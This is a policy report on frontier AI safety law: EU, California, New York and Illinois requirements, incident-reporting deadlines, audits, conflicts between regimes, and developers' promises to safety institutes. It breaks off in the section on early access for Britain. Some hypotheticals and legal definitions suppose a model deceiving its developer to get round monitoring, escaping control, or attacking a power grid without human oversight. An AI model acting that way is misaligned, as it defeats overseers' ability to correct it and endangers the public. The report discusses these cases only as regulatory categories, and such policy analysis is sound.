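# Can AI developers comply with separate safety testing rules in every jurisdiction?

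## What is the claim, and what do governments ask of developers?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Training costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so there are few frontier developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten. Governments worry that these models could help people build biological weapons, carry out large cyberattacks or escape human control. Since 2023, a growing number of governments have asked frontier developers to test for these dangers and show what they found.

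Legislators usually identify the most capable models by the amount of computation used to train them, because "most capable" is too vague for a statute. They count this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. California and New York put their main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's heavier duties start at 10^25 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue.

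Developers therefore face several sets of rules at once, along with requests from government testing bodies that they can often decline. Many developers and their trade groups say that separate rules in each jurisdiction are unworkable. That objection includes at least five complaints, and each needs its own evidence.

### National AI safety institutes

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Britain set up an early one around the time of its 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. An international network of institutes launched in 2024 with ten founding members, including Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, according to an article by Marta Granados Hernández for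 the think tank CEPA. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since created their own institutes.

Most of these bodies are laboratories, not regulators. UK AISI cannot impose a decision on a company. Its influence comes from its staff, some of whom it hired from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, and from knowledge that companies lack about national security threats. Granados Hernández reports that UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025. The European Commission's AI Office, by contrast, supervises general-purpose models under a binding law, the EU AI Act, and can designate a model as posing "systemic risk" even if its training used fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations.

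### Four kinds of demand

The first thing a government may ask for is access for its own testers, usually before release, which is known as pre-deployment testing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks up to June 2026, lists CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration considered going further in spring 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process in which models would be released only after they had been proven safe, but the executive order that followed in June created a voluntary scheme.

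Governments also ask developers to run tests themselves. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes the usual two-stage procedure. Staff first check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, for instance whether it could substantially help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model. The company sets out the thresholds and the procedure in a document called a safety framework.

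Under reporting rules, developers publish their safety frameworks, often with trade secrets removed, and notify authorities when something goes wrong. The deadline for notice varies by law and by the severity of the incident.

An independent auditor belongs to neither the developer nor the state. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using non-public information. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that would remain reliable even if someone were trying to deceive the auditor. No settled standard exists yet. At a Washington panel in December 2026, a trade group's chief executive said that lawmakers must first define what an AI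 audit would measure, and a Utah legislator worried about companies that choose and pay their own auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The table gives the status of each demand in late 2026. It draws on the CSIS comparison and, for the American dates, on *United States*, a summary by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

| Demand | Binding | Voluntary |
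|---|---|---|
| Access for a government tester | Proposed in Congress, not yet law | Agreements with CAISI and UK AISI |
| The developer's own tests | EU AI Act; California since January 2026; New York from January 2027 | Commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit |
| Reports to authorities or the public | EU AI Act; California; New York from January 2027 | Publication of safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments |
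| Independent audit or outside evaluation | Illinois, yearly audits from 2028 | EU Code of Practice, with two exceptions |

The EU's AI Act is binding but broad. It requires a model evaluation but doesn't specify whether insiders or outsiders must carry it out. The Code of Practice is voluntary and explains how to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it commit to using outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. In July 2025, Meta was the only US tech giant that had said it would not sign (Euronews, 2025), but refusing did not exempt it from the Act.

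In the United States and Britain, developers can therefore decline the strictest-sounding demand, which is to hand an unreleased model to a government laboratory. The binding duties there are mostly about paperwork and process. Mandatory testing by every government did not exist at the end of 2026.

### Duplication is not conflict

Two sets of rules duplicate each other when they require the same or similar work. A developer can comply with both, at extra cost. Two sets of rules conflict when complying with one means breaking the other, as would happen if one government ordered a developer to publish a test result that another had classified.

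Most differences between regimes do not prevent a developer from complying with all of them. For example, CSIS gives New York's deadline for reporting a safety incident as 72 hours and California's as 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. A company can meet both states' deadlines by always reporting within the shorter one, though it may have to investigate faster than it would choose.

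This matters because the word "patchwork", which comes up constantly in this debate, fits all three situations, and they need different remedies. Resolving a true conflict requires changing or setting aside one of the rules, whereas a government could resolve duplication by accepting a report written for another government.

### The versions of the claim, and who makes them

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made the conflict argument at the December panel. His example came from online safety, where some laws require a service to verify its users' ages while restricting the collection or storage of the data it would use to do so. Those requirements could well conflict, but they don't concern frontier model testing, so they aren't evidence that two safety frameworks conflict.

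He also said that states might define AI products differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a version of this argument that does concern frontier models. Two states could both write 10^26 operations into law but count them differently. They might disagree about whether to include the computation spent on generating artificial training data, or whether to count repeated steps twice when engineers restart a failed training run from an earlier point. A model could then be covered in one state and not in the other. This is a real drafting problem, and their paper came out before California passed its law. But a developer in that position can treat the model as covered everywhere, so the differences create uncertainty and perhaps unnecessary work rather than contradictory requirements.

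In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote that California, New York and Illinois had aligned on the core elements of their laws (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI has an interest in saying so, since it wants Congress to turn that common core into national law. Still, if the three laws share a core, it is hard to argue that they impose incompatible requirements on developers.

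The complaint about duplication has a clearer basis. In a letter to California's governor, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) said that the EU Code already created requirements similar to many that the state was considering. He asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the Code or a similar framework, or had entered a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Lehane wanted OpenAI to avoid doing similar work twice, but did not say that it would be unable to meet separate rules.

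CSIS agrees with him that the requirements overlap. All nine of the frameworks it compared require developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. If the requirements are close enough, one document might serve several governments with small changes, and duplication would then add little cost. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate therefore doesn't settle how much overlapping rules cost developers. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but these cover AI in general, and only a handful of state laws regulate frontier models.

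When Google agreed to sign the EU Code in July 2025, it warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that steps that slow approvals could chill the development and deployment of models in Europe. OpenAI's legislative blueprint for the US, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), also addresses delay. It accepts a mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, but with a deadline set in law. If CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. Lehane added in July that an undefined federal process would keep new tools from the people who defend critical infrastructure.

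These are reasonable things to want from a testing agency, even if it is the only one. An understaffed laboratory makes developers wait whether or not a second country also runs tests, and neither company named a release that a second government's test had delayed. Where testing is voluntary, developers also choose whether to wait for the result.

The security argument is that each outsider with access to an unreleased model creates another way for someone to steal or misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information they need, and to prove that they can protect it before they receive any. The most detailed treatment is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. It sorts access into three levels. At the shallowest,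 a tester types prompts and reads answers. At the middle level, the tester sees some of the model's internal workings and can retrain it on new data. At the deepest, the tester has everything, including the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Deeper access allows more rigorous tests but increases risks such as theft of the model and login credentials that still work after the job is over.

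Google paid for the project, and the severity ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, so they are informed judgements, not a count of breaches. The study covers private evaluators but not government bodies. Even if its findings are taken at face value, it ties the danger to how much access each tester receives, so ten institutes that can only send prompts may well pose less risk than one contractor with a copy of the weights. The argument is also no reason to object to a second safety report, which need not involve access to the model. Google's separate concern that the EU rules could expose trade secrets is about disclosure, so better security at a testing laboratory would not address it.

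The last version of the claim is that many regimes favour large firms, because a company with a big legal department can absorb costs that a small one cannot. In a 2025 letter, Lehane asked California to exempt smaller developers from requirements that "larger companies are in a better position to bear". In a 2026 post, he said that a patchwork diverts resources from safety, especially at start-ups. Schruers argued that some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult. This is plausible for AI law in general but fits frontier safety law badly, because the main duties in California and New York do not apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue. Small auditors may be more directly exposed. CSIS points out that Illinois also puts obligations on third-party evaluators, and warns that such duties could discourage the independent researchers who do much of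 this work.

In August 2026, OpenAI called on California to add rules to its frontier law, after OpenAI's own models had been involved in cybersecurity incidents (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A sceptic could read the request as a large company inviting rules that would burden its rivals more. Even so, a company that found state rules unworkable would be unlikely to ask for more of them.

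### What state legislators and civil society groups reply

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who once worked at Google, told the December panel that states had acted because Congress had not. His own bill illustrates what state legislators mean when they deny that they are creating chaos, because it was much like California's law. It would have applied above 10^26 operations, placed the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, and set a 15-day deadline for incident reports. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Utah Senate after the White House told the chamber's majority leader that it considered the bill unfixable. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) gives that history and reports Fiefia's answer to the patchwork complaint, which is that legislators from different states are working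 together because they share the concern. He co-chairs a national task force on state AI policy with a Democrat from Vermont.

The June 2026 draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted (overridden) state law by stopping states from regulating AI development for three years. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, signed a letter against it. They feared that the industry would use the provision in court to strike down state measures. On the panel, Fiefia objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Developers make nearly the same point when they complain of delay, but his concern is that rules will arrive too late. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

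Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said that if Congress passed a strong enough law, conflict preemption would resolve the remaining conflicts with state law. Under that long-standing doctrine, a state rule gives way where it directly contradicts a federal one. He said Congress would not need to override every state law on the subject, and should start by matching the strongest existing state protections. This is a good reply to Schruers, but it works only once a federal law exists and does not address conflicts between American and European rules.

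EPIC also disputes that the administration can override state laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court, and Butler wrote that the president has no authority to eliminate them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC said the same of the Federal Trade Commission in July 2026, when the agency proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws.

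Critics reply that the supposedly duplicate rules are not equivalent. The newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds makes this argument against OpenAI's 2025 letter in *The Safe Harbor Trap*. California's bill would make companies publish their safety protocols. On this reading, the EU Code mostly has companies give information to regulators and customers on request, and publication is optional, so a state that accepted a signature on the Code in place of its own rule would give up information its residents were due to receive. A voluntary agreement with CAISI is a still weaker substitute for a legal duty. The gap on publication may be narrower than the newsletter suggests, since CSIS lists publication among the duties common to all nine frameworks, though often in redacted or summarised form. The point about CAISI is harder to answer because a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement.

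CSIS illustrates that last concern with Mythos, a model that Anthropic declined to release publicly in April 2026 because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled that decision and that another company might have decided otherwise. It sees the state laws as useful trials that Congress can copy from. No federal frontier law was in force at the end of 2026, so removing the state laws would have left American developers with voluntary commitments rather than equivalent federal rules.

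The two camps' positions on frontier models are closer than their slogans. Schruers told the panel that a harmonised national approach was what mattered and that preemption for its own sake was not really an objective. Fiefia wanted states to keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, but was content for the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which frontier testing is meant to find.

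## Which binding rules apply to one frontier model, and do they conflict?

A company that offers a frontier model in both the EU and the United States must obey at least four binding safety laws: the EU AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Where the company is headquartered makes little difference. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes every major frontier developer in the world.

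Anyone comparing these laws needs to check the legal texts, because even good summaries get details wrong. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports, but CSIS gives the start date as January 2027. Illinois requires most incident reports within 72 hours, but CSIS gives the deadline as 15 days.

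### What each law requires

The AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and keep them secure. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the details. A developer that follows the Code sends the AI Office a Model Report before it puts a model on the European market. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report covers the model's characteristics and how the developer assessed and reduced its risks.

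California's law is the template for the other two states. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and its use of outside assessors. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

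New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced most of the original text with language from California. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expects the change to make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers the same ten framework topics as California's SB 53 in nearly the same words.

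Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the same ten topics and adds a yearly independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first such mandate in the United States. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), but the framework and audit duties start a year later. The Act's section on incidents has no such delay, though a summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could be read as saying that incident reports also start in 2028.

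| | EU (Act and Code) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 operations, or designation by the AI Office | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | No minimum | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Risks covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harms to society such as large-scale manipulation | Weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight, loss of control | Same as California | Same as California |
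| Safety framework | Yes | Yes, published | Yes, published | Yes, published, from 2028 |
| Outside evaluation or audit | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | Developer discloses whether it used any | Developer discloses whether it used any | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
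| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |

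A developer has to follow three state statutes, in California, New York and Illinois, and deal with three sets of officials, but most of what it has to write for them is the same. Lawyers writing about the Illinois Act have emphasized either the separate laws or the overlap. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the Act adds to an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine says it adopts substantially the same core requirements as California and New York.

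### Which models and developers the laws cover

States have so far counted training computation the same way, though Ball and Ramakrishnan had worried they would not. All three statutes use matching language to include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. None of them specifies how to treat artificial training data or restarted runs, so three regulators could still differ on those.

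The laws could also diverge. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. New York's new AI office can write its own regulations and may add reporting or publication requirements. If California raised its threshold and the others kept theirs, the three laws would no longer cover the same models.

The gap between Europe and the states is much larger, because the European threshold is a tenth as high. CSIS reports that the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. These are outside estimates, and the list of three is probably incomplete, since it includes no Google or Anthropic models. Even so, the proportions suggest that Europe's heavier duties cover several times as many models.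 That may change quickly. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above the American threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Smaller companies get most of their relief from the revenue test. In all three states, a developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations but earns $500 million or less must still publish a basic report with each model, giving facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need a safety framework, quarterly summaries or, in Illinois, an auditor. The main penalty sections of all three laws cover only large developers, so a small developer that missed an incident deadline would break the law but not face those fines.

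Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million, so a large group can't avoid the full rules by moving its training into a small subsidiary. The threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a start-up could release a very capable model, earn a great deal from it, and only come under the full rules the following January.

In Europe, even a small company that trains a model with 10^25 operations has the same four duties as Google. The maximum fine is €15 million or three per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. Every company with turnover below €500 million therefore faces the same €15 million maximum, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

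### Agreement on method, disagreement on harm

The CSIS comparison covers six state bills, including one that California's governor vetoed in 2024, as well as the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a model framework that Anthropic proposed. It shows wide agreement on how a developer should govern a model. Besides the four elements common to all nine, nearly all include security measures, and most protect whistleblowers. They differ on which companies have duties, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks count, and how bad the harm must be.

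The last two disagreements probably matter most to a developer. The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Europe sets no comparable minimum number of casualties. A serious incident there can be a single death, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

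A risk assessment written for California would therefore not meet all of Europe's requirements, which also cover risks such as whether the model could manipulate people on a large scale. An assessment written for Europe should cover most of what the states require, so Europe is the sensible place to start for a company that wants to do the work once, though the incident rules contain an exception.

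Outside evaluation is the least settled part of the method. Early versions of the RAISE Act required it, but lawmakers dropped the requirement after strong opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both laws now require a developer to explain how it uses third parties and to disclose how far they were involved with each model. Only Illinois kept a mandatory audit. Its auditor reports on whether the company complied with the law's sections on frameworks and transparency and whether its internal controls work, while an evaluator under the EU Code tests the model. A developer that hires both would not be duplicating work, although each would need to see some of the same confidential material.

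CSIS attributes the similarity between the rules more to the people involved than to one government copying another. Yoshua Bengio supported the California bill that failed in 2024, then chaired one of the working groups that wrote the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the Code and the report that California's governor commissioned after his veto. The same few companies lobbied everywhere. This explanation is plausible and gives some reason to expect later rules to be similar too. It also means that the measures the rules share, which CSIS describes as a minimum, reflect what those companies would accept.

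### Signing the EU Code, and what happens to a company that refuses

A company that signs the Code, as Google agreed to do, can use it to show that it meets the Act's four duties, at least until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A company that follows neither the Code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission (the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*).

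The incident reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days come from the Code. The Act itself requires a report "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did, has no fixed deadline but may have to persuade the Commission that it reported fast enough, so following the Code's deadlines is probably safest.

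Signing doesn't remove all uncertainty either. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* warned that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting a serious incident unclear. The Commission later issued a reporting template, in November 2025, with fields that match the information the Code asks for, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. But a template doesn't settle whether a given event is serious enough to report.

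The Act had no enforcement behind these duties for its first year. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the AI Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of €600 million, whereas the largest fine for a single violation in any of the three states is $3 million.

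No American state has a comparable power to test a model under these laws. State officials receive documents and can sue over missing or misleading ones. Developers in the West can generally decline to hand over a model, but the European power of access is an exception, at least once the model is on the European market. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said access would become mandatory "where necessary". The same article reports that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. This limits how many models the office can examine closely.

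The Commission has started by asking companies about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. More than 30 companies received the first requests, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, it left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. If answering regulators' questions informally can spare a company a formal request, part of the burden depends on the company's relationship with the AI Office, something that is hard to see from the legal text.

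### What the states ask for on top of the common core

One published document can meet the transparency report requirements of all three state laws. Each law lets developers include the report in a longer system card or model card, the technical document they usually publish with a model anyway. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, so a machine-readable model card with the required contents would meet this requirement in all three states. The developer would still have to send the AI Office a separate Model Report before the model reaches the European market, but it could draw on the same tests.

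Some of the state paperwork is harder to merge. New York and Illinois both prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts and, if the company is privately held, lists everyone who owns 5% or more. It must be renewed every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and either state can charge $1,000 for each day it is missing. California has no such filing. The New York and Illinois requirement is the closest the state laws come to a licence, but officials in those states don't decide whether a model is safe enough to operate.

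The Illinois audit is the largest addition. The auditor must have experience working with people who know frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The developer must provide any material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

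Developers send summaries of internal risks to three separate state offices every three months, unless they arrange a different schedule. The statutes don't prohibit sending the same summary to all three, so the duplication is fairly mild.

### One incident and everyone who has to hear about it

Suppose it is spring 2028 and all four laws apply in full. A developer that is above every threshold and has signed the EU Code learns that its model broke into a Spanish power company's control systems while running without meaningful human oversight. The attack wrecks equipment, causes more than $1 billion in damage and leaves part of the grid permanently unusable. Nobody's life is in immediate danger.

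The attack is a serious incident in Europe because it disrupted critical infrastructure. Although the damage is in Spain, it is also a critical safety incident in the three American states, whose definitions do not require the harm to occur within the state. The model acted without human oversight, but if criminals had directed it through each step, the attack would probably fall outside the states' definition of a catastrophic risk, and only the European report would be due.

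| Authority | Deadline | What the report must contain |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 days from becoming aware; updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's part in it, corrective action, root cause |
| California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, whether it involved internal use of a model |
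| New York's AI office, within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief that it happened | Same as California |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement; the reporting form also covers internal use |
| Illinois Attorney General | Same as the Illinois agency | Same as the Illinois agency |

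The European reporting contents and timetable come from the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), and the rest from the statutes. The Code is stricter in this case on both deadline and contents, and a report that met it would contain nearly everything the states require. The developer would need to add a line on whether the model was in internal use and a paragraph explaining why the event meets the states' definition of a critical safety incident. The same paragraph would work for all three states because they share that definition.

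It would then send the same document to five offices within two days, filing separately with each because each has its own reporting channel. But it would only need to investigate once, and the investigation is surely the expensive part.

Two days is not long enough to find the root cause of a complicated failure. The Code calls for updates every four weeks, which makes sense only if the first report can leave questions open, and all three states allow a developer to file an amended report later. A company could therefore send all five offices what it knows on the second day and then update them on the European schedule, which would give the states more than they require.

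The reporting periods also begin at different points. In Europe, ALLAI notes, the period begins when the developer reasonably suspects that the model caused the disruption. In New York and Illinois, it begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. In California, it begins when the developer discovers the incident. Suspicion usually comes before belief, so a company that acts on its first reasonable suspicion should be in time everywhere.

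Acting that early means some reports will turn out to be wrong, but the laws reduce the legal risk of making one. The state bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempt statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The Commission says reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal cautions that nobody yet knows whether this will hold in practice.

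### How the strictest deadline changes with the harm

The European rule is not always the strictest. The table below shows how the rules apply to the same developer under different facts. A dash means the event probably doesn't trigger a report under that law.

| What happened | EU Code | California | New York and Illinois | Earliest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grid attack described above | 2 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days |
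| The same attack, with hospital patients in imminent danger | 2 days | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| The developer loses control of a model and one person dies; the danger has passed | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Thieves copy the model's weights; nobody is hurt | 5 days | – | – | 5 days |
| A model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, greatly raising the risk of catastrophe; no harm yet | – | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
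| A model's advice seriously damages one user's health | 15 days | – | – | 15 days |

When life is in immediate danger, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The statutes don't prescribe what the warning must contain. One call to the right agency might satisfy all three laws, though a careful company would probably also alert each state's office. It should still file the ordinary reports afterwards.

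State laws require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, but developers must report a theft of those weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The EU Code requires them to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a tier that BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists alongside the two-day tier for infrastructure. A company that followed only the American rules could therefore have its weights stolen and have no duty under these three laws to tell anyone until somebody was hurt.

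The deceptive model is the reverse case, and the exception to the idea that meeting European rules is enough. All three states define a critical safety incident to include a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. No one needs to have been harmed. The European categories that CSIS lists all describe a harm or a security breach, so a developer that caught the model in time might have nothing to report to the AI Office. It might well report anyway, because the European criteria are so unclear.

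No single law is the strictest, but a developer can still build one procedure by taking the earliest deadline and the most complete report contents required for each type of event. CSIS says Europe allows more time than most of the American bills, which is true for a death but not for a damaged power grid. A developer above all the thresholds would have to decide within hours whether anyone is in danger, report infrastructure incidents within two days, and report anything else that meets the states' definition within three days. It would have at least five days to report the remaining European cases.

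### Whether any two of the rules conflict

None of these incidents forces a developer to break one of the four laws to obey another. The deadlines are all maximums, so a developer that meets the shortest one meets them all. The required contents do not contradict each other, so a developer can supply all of them. The rules on thresholds, frameworks and audits do not conflict either. Latham & Watkins says the Code's requirements "may conflict" with companies' existing processes and ways of assigning responsibility, which companies can change.

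The publication rules don't conflict, even though the states require documents on a public website and the European Model Report goes to a regulator. The AI Act's confidentiality rule protects information that the authorities obtain, but it does not stop a developer from publishing its own findings. Incident reports don't create a conflict either, since all three states exempt them from their public records laws.

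The state laws have a small gap: they don't let a developer redact a published document to comply with foreign law. They allow redactions only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. If a European court or regulator ordered a company to keep secret something that California required it to publish, and none of these grounds applied, the company could not obey both. The AI Act's duties for these models do not currently appear to require such an order, and legislators could close the gap by adding a few words.

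Combining everything in one document carries a legal risk that the comparison tables don't show. In all three states, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published framework. If a company includes its European promises on large-scale manipulation in the framework it publishes for California, it may give three state attorneys general grounds to sue over a promise that no state required. A cautious lawyer would therefore keep the European additions in a separate document, even where a single document would meet every requirement.

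California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, or where federal law overrides it. All three states can also accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own.

The most serious potential conflict comes from US export controls, not safety laws. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. Since August, the European Commission has had the power to demand access to a model to evaluate it. If the Commission demanded that its European staff be given access to a model under such a directive, the developer could not obey both governments unless the US made an exception. A developer might avoid the problem by keeping the model off the European market, but that would not help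 if the model was already on sale there when the directive was issued. In its first reported requests, the Commission asked companies for information rather than access to their models, so those requests did not test this conflict.

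## What have developers promised to national AI safety institutes?

UK AISI and CAISI have no legal power to demand access to frontier models, as the European Commission does, so they rely on what developers agree to give them. Since 2023, developers have explicitly agreed to early access only for the British and American governments, and have promised others little more than cooperation. Press reports have sometimes treated these promises as a general commitment to let governments test new models before release, which is broader than the wording supports.

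### Early or priority access for Britain

Developers made their first promise to Britain. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak had secured the promise about three weeks earlier, when he met the three chief executives in Downing Street. His officials negotiated the wording with the companies but left the technical details for later.

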